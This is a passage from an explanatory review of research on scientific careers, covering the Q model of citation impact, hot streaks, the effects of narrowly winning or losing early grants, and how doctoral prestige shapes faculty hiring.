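The calculation is too optimistic in two ways. It uses ten years of citations, but a young researcher's papers may have been out for only one or two. It also assumes that luck is independent from paper to paper, but three papers from one doctoral project share a topic, a supervisor and often a lucky or unlucky idea. On the other hand, the physicists all had careers of at least 20 years, and Q probably varies more among newcomers, some of whom will soon leave. If the variance of log Q were twice as large among newcomers, differences in Q would account for 58% of the variation at three papers, instead of 40%.

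Sinatra and colleagues are more optimistic about small samples, reporting that the error in Q falls below 10% after 20 papers. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 22% that their own variances imply. For physicists with long careers, they also used the first 20 papers to forecast the h-index at the 40th. The actual h-index fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of the physicists, but it should have done so for about 95% if the model's uncertainty estimates were correct. The h-index is also easy to forecast, for the reasons Penner and colleagues gave.

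The software data show the same need for long records. Ibrahim and Zaki randomly split each programmer's works into two halves and compared the average impact of each half. The correlation was only 0.29 among people with at least three works, and 0.53 among those with at least ten.

### Comparing luck across creative fields

Janosov and colleagues fitted the same model to careers in 28 creative fields, replacing citations with the number of ratings for films and books and the number of plays for songs. For each field, they calculated luck's share of the variation in impact by dividing the variance of log p by the total variance. The shares ranged only from 51% for classical music and hip-hop to 56% for space science and astronomy. Theoretical computer science, at 52%, was among the fields least affected by luck.

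These shares are much lower than the 82% that Sinatra and colleagues' variances give for physics. Janosov and colleagues' fitted values for physics imply 54%. The two studies used different databases, and Janosov and colleagues rescaled impact to a common range before fitting, but neither difference clearly explains such a large gap.

Their own examples suggest that the newer estimates understate how much people differ. They give the film director Christopher Nolan a Q of 1,719 and Michael Curtiz, who made *Casablanca*, a Q of 4.8. With the variance they fitted for directors, the two men are nine standard deviations apart. A gap that wide should hardly ever occur, even between the best and worst of many thousands of directors, yet they describe Curtiz's Q as only modest.

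The disagreement affects how much selectors can learn from a short publication record. If luck's share were 54%, three papers would be a good guide to a physicist's Q, because 72% of the variation in estimates would be real instead of 40%. Sinatra and colleagues' figure is safer for physics, because their variances for luck and Q add up to about the spread they observed in citations. The estimates for the 28 fields are too close together, and the fitting too doubtful, to support a claim that success depends less on luck in computer science than in astronomy.

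Janosov and colleagues also used a survivor sample, because they included only people with at least 10 papers or films (20 for art directors), 50 books or 80 songs.

### What Q measures

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a researcher's sustained ability to turn projects into high-impact papers. They acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if Q measured some other lasting advantage, and they list education, current institution, gender and the size and dynamics of the research field as possible influences. The main patterns remained when they repeated the analysis using only solo papers, dividing credit among coauthors, or looking within one area of physics. Removing one collaborator at a time also made little difference to a person's Q, but that test does not account for the benefit of a whole career spent in well-connected laboratories.

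Simkin showed that persistent differences between researchers can arise without any differences in ability. The argument starts from evidence that scientists copy many citations from other papers' reference lists. Simkin and a colleague had earlier estimated that about 80% of citations are copied, based on how often identical misprints recur across papers.

Simkin's simulation begins with 1,000 identical scientists, who each publish 25 papers at the same time. In the first round, papers receive citations at random. In each later round, which represents six months, 90% of citations are copied from the round before, and a citation is more likely to be copied if the cited author already has many citations in total. The other 10% are self-citations. Scientists who were lucky in the first round therefore attract more citations to all their papers, including those that received few at first.

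After 20 rounds, or ten years, the results resembled Sinatra and colleagues' data: differences between papers followed one bell curve, and differences between people followed another. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, compared with a chance of about 0.2% under the luck-only model. Some of these scientists would have a much higher calculated Q than others, although they all started out the same.

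This is a serious objection to reading Q as talent, but the simulation publishes all 25 papers at once, so it can't show how success changes over a career, which would be the best test. If growing reputation were the main source of Q, later papers should do better than earlier ones. Among the physicists, the biggest hit was no more likely to come late than early, and Q was about the same in both halves of a career. This counts against a reputation that keeps building for decades, but it does not rule out one that forms within the first few papers and then levels off, or an advantage that a person had from the start.

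Ibrahim and Zaki tried to separate a lasting personal factor from momentum that fades. They measured how strongly the impacts of two works by the same programmer are correlated when the works are k places apart in the career, and fitted the curve

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

The term Bρᵏ represents momentum because it shrinks as the works get further apart. A stays constant, so it represents whatever is permanent about the person. The estimate of A was 0.25 in each of two separate halves of the sample, so works far apart in a career still resemble each other, as the Q model predicts.

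They also concluded that the permanent factor accounts for only about a fifth of the persistence in impact, calculated as A/(A + B). This result deserves little weight. A + B is the height of the curve at a distance of zero, where there are no pairs of works to compare, and by their figures it is about 1.3, though a correlation cannot exceed 1. At the distances they could observe, the permanent factor accounted for nearly all of the correlation in their main analysis. They describe the division as unsettled, and other reasonable ways of handling a gap in the data raised the permanent factor's share from a fifth to a third or to 100%.

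Even the permanent factor need not be skill. Ibrahim and Zaki call it positional advantage, because a programmer's visibility and place in a network of projects can last as long as talent does. They also compared the same programmers before 2020 and after the start of 2023, when AI coding tools had become common. The permanent factor grew no more than it had in an earlier group that simply got older, but the margin of error was so wide that the comparison could have missed a change of about 0.2 in either direction, nearly as large as the factor itself.

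Prizes offer a check on Q that does not directly count citations. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q ranked Nobel laureates above other physicists better than the h-index, total citations or paper counts did. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, replied that even a good ranking can produce mostly false alarms when winners are rare. From Sinatra and colleagues' graphs, Simkin estimated that the sample contained 25 laureates and that only five of them were among the 25 physicists with the highest Q. Chance alone would put fewer than one there, so Q does help identify laureates, but by this estimate 20 of the 25 physicists with the highest Q had not won the prize.

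Simkin first estimated the correlation between Q and winning a Nobel Prize at 0.19. In *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or Abel Prize* (2021), Simkin revised it to 0.65, using a method better suited to rare prizes. The new figure is the correlation between Q and the ranking the Nobel committee would presumably give if it ranked every physicist. Squaring 0.65 shows that this ranking accounts for 42% of the variation in Q, and Simkin concludes that most of this variation comes from factors unrelated to talent.

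That conclusion assumes the committee's ranking measures talent perfectly. Nobel Prizes usually reward one discovery, while Q is designed to give little weight to any single paper, so even a perfect measure of sustained ability would not match the prizes exactly. But committee members know which physicists are famous, which could make Q look more closely related to talent than it is.

Simkin also cites a finding by Janosov and colleagues that popularity in the arts had little to do with approval. The correlation between how many ratings a book had and how high they were was 0.02, and the correlation between a film's number of ratings and its critics' scores was 0.15. Simkin infers that a high Q reflects skill at marketing more than skill at making good work. The book figure is weak support for this, because people mostly read books they expect to like, so an obscure novel with 50 devoted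 readers can score as well as a classic that millions of students had to read.

Some researchers' papers are consistently cited more than others', and luck alone would not produce such consistency. But the evidence doesn't show how much of a person's Q would remain if they changed university, field or collaborators. If none of these change, a forecast based on Q can work whatever the cause of the person's Q. A fellowship that moves physicists into a new field has less reason to trust such a forecast, because the move may remove some of the advantages that made their earlier papers so widely cited.

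## Hot streaks and the timing of a researcher's best work

In the Q model, a researcher's ability is constant, so a run of outstanding papers can only be luck. That is hard to believe of some careers, such as Albert Einstein's. He finished three papers that transformed physics between March and June 1905. Dashun Wang, who had helped discover the random impact rule, wondered how likely such a year would be if timing were random, according to Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school.

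Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for similar bursts in the careers of 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017). They measured impact by auction prices for artworks, IMDB user ratings for films, and citations ten years after publication for papers. Everyone included had produced at least 15 works, over at least 20 years for scientists and at least 10 for artists and directors.

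### How the best works cluster

Each person's best, second-best and third-best works each fell at a random point in the sequence of their works, but the three tended to be close together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. In a career of 40 papers, that raises the probability from 5% to about 8%, so the top two are still usually not consecutive. The effect was larger for long runs of good work. Scientists were about 20 times as likely to publish 20 papers in a row above their own median as they would be if their papers were in random order.

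Liu and colleagues explained the clustering with a simple model. The logarithm of each paper's citations comes from a bell curve, and the centre of the curve, Γ, has two possible values:

Γ = Γ_H during a hot streak, and Γ = Γ₀ at all other times

In their simulated scientific careers, Γ₀ was 3, Γ_H was 4 and the streak lasted four years. Both Γ values are natural logarithms of citations, so a typical paper gets about 20 citations in normal times and 55 during the streak. Citations in the simulations vary enough between papers that a random paper from the streak gets more than a random ordinary paper by the same person only about 71% of the time.

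Simulated careers with one such streak, starting at a random paper, had the same clustering as real ones. Liu and colleagues also simulated streaks that build up or fade gradually. If streaks started suddenly and then faded, a person's very best works would tend to come before the next best. In real careers the six best works came in random order, which matched only the model with a sudden start and a sudden end.

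Hot streaks that start at random are compatible with the random impact rule. If a streak is equally likely to begin at any point in a career, and most researchers' biggest hits come during streaks, then the biggest hits will also be spread evenly over careers. The only difference is that the timing of one hit helps predict the timing of a researcher's other hits. Streaks are also compatible with a Q that looks stable. In a career of 50 papers, a ten-paper streak that fell entirely in one half would raise the estimate of Q for that half by about 50%, and the test of Q's stability could easily have missed a difference of that size.

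### How common streaks are

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to each real career, allowing up to three streaks per person.

| | Artists | Film directors | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one streak | 91% | 82% | 90% |
| Only one, among those with any | 64% | 80% | 68% |
| Most common length | 5.7 years | 5.2 years | 3.7 years |

A streak typically took up about a fifth of a scientist's career. Scientists published no more papers during a streak than in other periods of the same length, so an employer could not detect one by counting papers. After a streak, the average impact of their work returned to about its earlier level. Some of this fall is due to the method, which picks out the best stretch of a finished career, so whatever follows has to be worse.

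The most serious criticism concerns how Liu and colleagues detected streaks. In *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on 100,000 authors with long careers and at least 30 papers each. They confirmed that top papers cluster in time, but argued that the 90% share and the streak length of about four years depend on how Liu and colleagues smoothed the data before fitting the model.

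The smoothing replaced each paper's score with the average over a window of neighbouring papers, which covered 10% of the career or five papers, whichever was more. Suppose a researcher has 50 papers, all with 20 citations except one in the middle with 400. When the averages are calculated on logarithms, the five that include the highly cited paper are about 36 citations, and the rest are 20. The smoothed record therefore contains a run of five raised scores, just long enough to count as a streak under Liu and colleagues' rules, although only one paper was unusual.

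When Higashide and colleagues widened the smoothing window, the streaks got longer, and the most common length matched the window. Only about 30% of researchers had a streak when they fitted the model without smoothing. They call this last test an incomplete replication because they fitted only 500 careers and allowed one streak in each.

They also proposed a simpler definition, in which a streak is any five consecutive papers that include at least three from the top 10% of the person's own work. About 35% of the scientists had one. This figure isn't a reliable count of real streaks either, because chance alone would produce some. If the order of papers were random, about 8% of people with 40 papers and about a quarter of those with 100 would meet the definition. It is well established that a scientist's top papers cluster together, but the share of scientists who have a real hot streak remains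 uncertain.

The two studies also disagree about timing. By the simpler definition, streaks were more common near the beginning and end of a career than in the middle, while single hits were spread evenly. The early peak was fairly consistent across fields, but many fields had no late peak. Early streaks often involved repeated work with the same few coauthors, such as a mentor's group. Early streaks may be overrepresented partly because the sample included only researchers whose careers lasted at least 20 years, and an early run of success may help a person stay in research that long.

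### Nobel laureates

*Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) fitted the hot streak model to the careers of Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine, using only papers from before the prize. The laureates averaged 1.93 streaks each, with field averages ranging from 1.67 in physics to 2.08 in chemistry. Their streaks had a median length of eight years. The most common length was about 5.2 years, compared with 3.7 for the scientists in the earlier study.

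Of the prize-winning works, 88% fell within a streak, only 1.42 times what chance would produce. Chance alone would have put about 62% of them in a streak, so streaks must have covered well over half of the laureates' papers before the prize. A period that covers most of a person's work is hard to distinguish from high ability throughout, so the 88% figure is not strong evidence that great discoveries come in bursts. The estimates may also have the smoothing problem that Higashide and colleagues found.

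In their first five years of publishing, future laureates averaged 11.15 papers, compared with 6.59 for scientists who started in the same discipline and year. Their papers were also about six times as likely to be among the top 1% most cited in their field and year. A large gap remained after Li and colleagues left out the laureates who had produced their prize-winning work in those years.

### Exploring before a streak and concentrating during it

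If streaks started completely at random, no one could do anything to bring one about. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) asked whether people change what they work on when a streak begins. They compared exploration (trying varied topics) with exploitation (concentrating on one).

To find a scientist's topics, they linked any two of that person's papers that cited some of the same sources, and treated each densely linked group as a topic. For artists they used image-recognition software to group paintings by style, and for directors they grouped films by plot and cast. They then measured variety with entropy:

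H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log n

Here p₁ is the share of works on the first topic, p₂ the share on the second, and so on, and n is the number of works. Ten papers on one topic give an H of 0, five on each of two topics give 0.30, and ten on ten different topics give 1. John Fenn, whose late work won the chemistry prize, had an H of 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on a technique called electrospray ionization.

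In all three groups, people's work was more varied before a streak, and less varied during it, than around randomly chosen dates in their careers. Scientists also explored more just before a streak than they had earlier in their careers.

Liu and colleagues divided careers into episodes of exploration, when a person's work was more varied than their own average, and exploitation, when it was less varied. They then checked how often a hot streak began when one gave way to the other. For scientists, a shift from exploration to exploitation was 19.2% more likely than the average episode to coincide with the start of a streak. The increase was 20.5% for artists and 13.8% for directors. Exploration alone and exploitation alone were each less likely than average to coincide with the start of a streak.

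For scientists, the 19.2% relative increase is a rise from a baseline of 7.3% to only 8.7%. Of 1,000 shifts from exploration to exploitation, about 87 would coincide with the start of a streak, compared with 73 of 1,000 average episodes. A funder who backed scientists because they had just narrowed their focus would rarely catch the start of a streak.

The same study also reports a more impressive figure, but for a different question. A statistical model predicted which of the topics a scientist had explored would become their focus during the streak, with an AUC of 0.83. Using the model requires already knowing that a streak is coming and when it will start.

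Liu and colleagues also tested six other explanations for why streaks begin.

| Possible cause | What the careers showed |
|---|---|
| One breakthrough leads to several papers | The best paper in a streak was as likely to follow the second best as to precede it |
| The scientist switches to a new topic | New topics were no more common than at random dates |
| The scientist finds more prominent coauthors | The top coauthor's h-index was about the same as at random dates |
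| The scientist moves to another institution | Moves were less common during streaks than expected |
| The scientist wins new grants | Neither the number of grants nor the money differed detectably |
| The topic later becomes popular | Any gain was negligible beside the rise in impact |

These results make it unlikely that any one of these factors causes most streaks, but they don't rule out that grants or moves sometimes help. For example, Liu and colleagues counted grants by matching scientists to a funding database using surname, first initial and affiliation, and mistaken matches could hide a real difference.

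Success could also cause focus, because a scientist whose paper attracts attention has good reason to write more on the same subject. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback may influence what people choose to work on. Their regressions controlled for career stage and average impact, but no one assigned scientists to explore or to focus, so the result remains a correlation.

Citations can make one hit look like several, because someone who discovers a researcher through a famous paper may also read and cite their papers from around the same time. Li and colleagues note that winning a Nobel may increase citations to a laureate's earlier work. The test of whether the best paper came first would not rule this out, because the extra attention can also reach papers written before the hit. Large collaborations can produce streaks too, since they often publish many papers at once. Higashide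 and colleagues found that papers with more than 100 authors were about ten times as common in streaks as in other periods.

High citation counts also don't show that the papers in a streak broke new ground. The disruption index is meant to measure this by comparing how often later papers cite a work without its sources and how often they cite both. Higashide and colleagues report that scientists with early streaks produced less disruptive work by this measure than those with later streaks, even during the streak itself. A young researcher's run of well-cited papers may therefore mainly develop a mentor's ideas.

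Exploration also seems to have a downside. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) compared 87,419 scientists whose careers lasted at least 40 years. Those who explored the most fields remained more likely to write highly disruptive papers, but they published substantially fewer papers a year throughout their careers. Li and colleagues found that Nobel laureates often changed topic after winning, and that the average impact of their papers fell by 11.1% in the year after the prize before recovering by the fourth year. They do not claim that the change of topic caused the fall, but an employer who judged the laureates on two years of new papers would have underrated them.

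### Forecasting from a record that may contain a streak

A hot streak can make forecasts too high or too low. For example, a researcher might publish the same number of papers each year of a 20-year career. The papers normally get 20 citations each, but those published during a hot streak in years 7 to 10 get 55 each.

An employer who forecasts at the end of year 10 from the last four years of papers will expect 55 citations per paper, but the actual figure for the next ten years will be 20. A forecast from the full ten-year record would be 34, which is still too high but much closer. An employer who forecasts at the end of year 6 will expect 20 citations per paper, but the average over the remaining 14 years will be 30.

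In practice, the employer cannot tell which of these situations applies. Liu and colleagues measured each paper's citations ten years after publication, so their method can identify a four-year streak only long after it has ended. An employer using early citations instead might notice a run of successful papers after two or three years, when most of the streak is over. If a candidate has only three or four papers, high citation counts could come from a high Q, a streak or a single lucky project.

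A possible future streak is also a weak reason to hire someone with an undistinguished record. Even if the 90% figure were right, it would apply only to scientists who had published for at least 20 years. Higashide and colleagues point out that people who never have a streak may leave research sooner, but neither study could test this because both left out short careers.

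## Whether an early success causes later ones

A young researcher who wins a prestigious fellowship usually goes on to win more money than one who applied and failed. The winner may already have been the better researcher, or the fellowship may have created later opportunities. The findings on hot streaks and a stable Q don't settle the question, because both describe patterns in finished careers. Funding competitions offer a better test, because some applicants win money while others who are almost identical do not.

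### Cumulative advantage and the sacred spark

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown ones too little. The name comes from the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto everyone that hath shall be given". Most of the evidence came from Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and Merton later conceded that she should have been a coauthor.

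Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), describes a pair of papers that the biologists Lewontin and Hubby published back to back. They had shared all the work and took turns as senior author. The paper with Lewontin as senior author received about 525 citations, and the other about 310. The two men attributed the gap to Lewontin's greater fame at the time, but one paper described a method and the other its results, so the difference in content may explain part of it.

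Cumulative advantage is the same idea applied to whole careers rather than just credit. Recognition brings jobs, money and assistants, so a small early lead can grow into a large one, even if the early lead was due to luck.

The rival view is that researchers differ in ability and drive from the start, and early success only shows who has more. Sociologists call this the "sacred spark" hypothesis. Kwiek and Szymula's finding that differences in output persist fits either explanation.

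Allison and Stewart (1974), in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists*, reasoned that if advantages accumulate, output should become more unequal as a generation of scientists ages. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone publishes the same amount and close to 1 when one person publishes everything. In a survey of about 2,000 American scientists, inequality was higher in the older groups, especially in chemistry, physics and mathematics. But they compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they aged.

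Mittermeir and Knorr did not find this pattern when they surveyed 4,057 scientists in six European countries for *Scientific productivity and accumulative advantage* (1979). Among those who had published recently, the Gini index rose from 0.25 for beginners to 0.35 after six or seven years, then fell to 0.30 for the most experienced.

In *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, Allison, Long and Krauze (1982) followed real cohorts of chemists and biochemists and found that inequality grew for papers but not for citations. They also showed that the original reasoning was flawed, because cumulative advantage need not make output more unequal. If one researcher publishes two papers a year and another four, and success raises both rates by half, they now publish three and six. The second still produces two thirds of the total, so the Gini index is the same. In their model, inequality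 grows only if some people's advantages build up faster than others'. The sacred spark could also make inequality grow, if less able researchers gradually turn to other work. Measuring inequality by age therefore can't show which explanation is right.

### How a grant cut-off separates the two

A grant cut-off creates a natural experiment, because applicants just above and just below it should be nearly alike, even in traits nobody recorded. Different reviewers could easily have reversed their order. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 620 funded Australian grants, which found that 59% would have been turned down under some other selections of reviewers.

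If later success depended only on ability, it would rise smoothly with rank, so a sudden jump at the award cutoff is the effect of the award. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

Comparing winners and losers near the funding line works only if the funder follows the scores. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of postdoctoral awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), warns that many programmes do not fit this method. If officials fund applicants they prefer from below the line, the winners and losers near it may not have been comparable beforehand.

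### Dutch early-career grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the Veni, a €250,000 grant for people who have recently finished a doctorate. The Dutch research council awarded it strictly by score, and the paper compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
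|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more than the narrow losers from Dutch and European grants, not counting the Veni itself. The winners' total was more than double the losers'. No other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly in the chance of winning a mid-career grant, so the gap is hard to explain by ability.

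The winners' research doesn't explain it either. Papers, citations and h-indices did not jump at the line, either before the competition or after it.

Part of the gap arose because some losers stopped applying. Losers had not left academia or moved abroad more often than winners, so this was mostly a choice. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 25% of narrow losers and 44% of narrow winners succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would close about 30% of the gap. If the extra applications had instead succeeded at the winners' 44% rate, they would close about half of it. Both estimates are rough, because the losers who kept applying may have been stronger than those who gave up.

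The rest of the gap came from the winners' higher success rate. Bol and colleagues could not tell whether this was because reviewers were more generous to applicants with a Veni or because the grant had given winners time to write better proposals.

### Near misses for US health grants

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) reports a more surprising result for the R01, a major NIH grant worth $1.3 million over five years on average. The study compared 561 scientists who narrowly won the grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly lost. All of them had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups had been alike on all 11 traits examined, including past papers, citations and the standing of their institutions.

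Narrowly missing NIH funding made researchers more likely to leave the NIH system. A year later, the share still active in the system was about 11 percentage points lower among near misses than among narrow winners, and the gap was about the same in the seventh year. In a regression estimate, one near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the system by 12.6 percentage points. "Active" meant applying for or receiving NIH money, so some of those who left may have continued their research elsewhere.

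The near misses who stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, and their papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits (among the 5% most cited in their field and year), compared with 13.3% for the winners. A similar gap remained in the next five years. Clinical trials also cited 34% of the near misses' papers, compared with 28% of the winners'.

The near misses did this with slightly less money. They received $0.29 million less per person from the NIH over the first five years, and after that the difference disappeared. Since an average R01 is worth $1.3 million, many of those who stayed must have won NIH money soon after their rejection. The result therefore applies more to people who had a brief setback than to people who went without funding.

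### Did the weaker losers simply leave?

Rejection might improve people by teaching them something or making them work harder. It might also just remove the weakest, so that the rejected people who remain look better than the winners, whose weakest members are still included.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because weaker researchers had left their group. They removed winners until the same share remained as among the near misses, choosing those with many papers and few hits because their removal would raise the winners' average most. The near misses still had 17% higher odds of producing a hit. Wang and colleagues concluded that the departures could not fully explain the gap and that the setback itself seemed to improve those who persevered.

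The test is less conservative than it looks, because it assumes that anyone who stays after losing would also have stayed after winning. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom will write highly cited papers whether they win or lose. Among the losers, 45 of these strong researchers and 15 of the others stay, so 75% of the remaining losers are strong. Among the winners, who have less reason to apply for more money, 35 strong and 35 weaker researchers stay. Removing ten weaker winners makes the groups equal in size, but only 58% of the remaining winners are strong, so the losers look better even though rejection didn't improve anyone.

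Wang and colleagues got the same result when they counted anyone still publishing as active, which makes this explanation less likely. But the more the losers who leave differ from those who stay, the more the comparison can mislead.

### The replication across six funders

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated both studies in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom. Most programmes had no strict cut-off, so the team estimated one and compared the five funded applications closest to it with the five closest unfunded ones. This design is weaker than the Dutch one.

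Early winners were more likely to win later grants, but the difference was small among applicants near the funding line (20% against 18%), with about a 9% probability that the true effect was zero or negative. A statistical model covering all applicants suggested the same mechanism that Bol and colleagues had found, which is that winners are more likely to apply again. Within five years, an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again after winning and 29% after losing. Earlier funding did not reliably raise later review scores, so these reviewers don't seem to have favoured past winners.

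*Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates a research world in which AI agents play the scientists. Every applicant near the funding cutoff reapplies, and those who narrowly win gain no detectable advantage in later funding. This fits the view that reapplying is important, but the agents' behaviour is poor evidence of how people respond to rejection.

The evidence that a setback helps was weaker. Among applicants near the funding line who applied again, losers had published better-cited work between the two applications than winners, averaging 6.35 times their field's citation rate compared with 3.90. But when Traag and colleagues included everyone near the line, whether or not they reapplied, winners and losers had about the same later citations. The setback effect also disappeared for every funder when they looked at applications ten years apart instead of five. One of the paper's peer reviewers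 noted that the five-year result seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

Traag and colleagues suggest that rejected applicants are especially likely to apply again if their recent papers have done well. This is now the more likely explanation of the setback effect, though they lacked the paper-by-paper records to confirm it. They also lacked NIH data, so rejection may still have helped some of the American scientists.

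### Money and citations

The Dutch and American results concern different outcomes and different people, so both can be true even though they seem to conflict. Bol and colleagues counted the later funding of everyone near the funding cutoff, including those who never applied again and so received nothing. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons covered people who stayed in the NIH system. A funding gap can therefore persist across the whole group while closing among those who keep applying.

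Higher impact among the researchers who stay also need not mean more important research overall. Suppose 80 of 100 narrow winners and 68 of 100 near misses stay, and each publishes the same number of papers. At the hit rates from the first five years, the near misses as a group would produce only about 3% more hits, because their additional departures would offset nearly all of the gain from their higher hit rate.

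Grants from other funders also seem to increase later research funding more than research output. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK Medical Research Council with 406 unsuccessful finalists. Winners later brought in more research money but had no detectable advantage in papers or citations overall. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, with no such difference among men, but for citations per year the gap between the women's and men's estimates could be due to chance. The comparison used statistical weighting to balance recorded traits, rather than comparing applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, so the panel may have seen strengths in the winners that were not recorded in the data.

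*Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (IZA, 2023) reports a similar result for European Research Council applicants near the funding cutoff. Those who narrowly won were more likely to receive other EU grants than those who narrowly lost, but they were not clearly more productive, except among early-career applicants in physics. Top-ranked winners did become more productive than losers, but they may already have been improving faster, so this comparison is less like a natural experiment.

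### Reading an award on a CV

An early award is partly evidence of quality and partly a cause of later success, and the studies allow a rough estimate of each share. Across the six funders, 26% of all early winners later won a further grant, compared with 15% of losers. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the gap was only two or three points. If the award has the same effect on everyone, it accounts for about a quarter of the 11-point difference, and the rest comes from existing differences between winners and losers. The award mattered more in the Dutch data, where the €180,000 gap at the cutoff was 40% of the €450,000 gap between the best and worst applicants.

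Later successes on a CV therefore do not independently confirm the first. A candidate with a fellowship, a large grant and a professorship may have gained the grant and professorship partly because they narrowly won the fellowship. Another candidate with equally good papers may have fewer awards because they missed the fellowship by one rank and were discouraged from applying again. A selector can partly correct for this by giving extra weight to work that each candidate finished before the first award, and by judging their later work against the money and time they had.

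A rejection near the funding cutoff should count for very little, because it is weak evidence of lower ability and the American result is too uncertain to justify preferring people who have failed. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which is a cheap way to keep good ones from giving up.

Selectors should also be careful with slow starters. Merton cites a study of 120 university physicists in which only five of the 30 who began slowly (17%) ever became highly productive. The study deliberately oversampled productive and eminent physicists, but it could not include people who left for lack of funding and might have flourished later with it.

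## Prestige of the doctoral institution and the employer

A job at a prestigious university might bring later advantages, as a narrowly won grant can. Professors at prestigious universities publish more, collect more citations and win more awards than professors elsewhere, and they typically trained at prestigious universities too. A selector reading a CV could therefore take either the doctoral institution or the employer as a sign of ability. To find out how informative each is, researchers first need a measure of prestige that doesn't depend on research output.

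### Inferring prestige from hiring

Hiring records supply such a measure. A university counts as prestigious if other prestigious universities hire its graduates. The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it for all universities at once. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, used a method called SpringRank. It gives every university a score and adjusts the scores until this sum over all hires is as small as possible:

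Σ (sₜ − sₑ − 1)²

Here sₜ is the score of the university where a person trained, and sₑ is the score of the university that employs them. Each hire pulls the scores towards a one-point lead for the university that trained the person. If Birch University hires eight of Ash University's graduates and Ash hires two of Birch's, the sum is smallest when Ash is 0.6 points ahead. The lead would be 1 if all ten people had gone from Ash to Birch, and 0 if five had gone each way. The calculation doesn't use any information about papers or citations.

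*Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore, 2015) covers nearly 19,000 professors of business, computer science and history. A quarter of universities had trained 71% to 86% of them, depending on the field. According to a Slate article co-written by Clauset (2015), 18 universities had trained half of the computer science professors, and eight had trained half of the history professors.

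Wapman and colleagues extended the analysis to 295,089 professors in 107 fields at US universities that award doctorates. Of those with American doctorates, 80% had trained at 20.4% of universities, and 13.8% had trained at five: Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford. Few professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them; in mathematics and computing, only 13% did.

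Some of this concentration develops after hiring, because professors from universities that train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year. Counting current professors therefore overstates how much hiring committees favoured elite graduates.

### Getting a job and doing research

Hiring records show who becomes a professor, not who produces the most research. Elite graduates might get more jobs because they are better researchers or because hiring committees favor prestigious universities. In *Academia is not a meritocracy*, Farrell quotes Clauset and colleagues' conclusion that there is "a specific and significant preference for hiring faculty with prestigious doctorates", beyond any difference in productivity.

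Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) replied, in *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection*, that large gaps in hiring can come from much smaller gaps in output. They scored 1,871 psychology doctoral students by adding up the impact factors of the journals each student had published in. An impact factor is roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers. Students at the top ten universities averaged 11.7 points, compared with 5.7 at lower-ranked universities.

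In their model, scores follow an exponential distribution, so the share of students above a hiring bar of c points is e^(−c/average). With these averages, raising the bar sharply reduces that share.

| Hiring bar | Top-ten students above it | Other students above it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 65% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 20 points | 18% | 3% | 6 |

A committee that looked only at scores and required at least 20 would hire students from the top ten at six times the rate of the others. The gap in hiring therefore doesn't prove favouritism, though Miuccio and colleagues don't claim that the gap rules it out. Journal scores could also reflect some favouritism, if a famous adviser's name helps a student get into a good journal.

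Miuccio and colleagues describe students in the two groups as very similar, although one group's average was twice the other's. The description fits the typical students. The published test statistics imply an AUC of about 0.56, so a random student from the top ten outscored a random student from elsewhere only slightly more often than not. The difference in averages must come mostly from a small number of very productive students, who are also the most likely to become professors.

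### Where researchers trained and where they work

Most people who work at elite universities also trained at one, so a simple comparison can't show whether their extra papers are due to where they trained or where they work. *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by comparing matched pairs drawn from 2,453 computer science faculty, the same group whose yearly output rarely followed the standard career curve.

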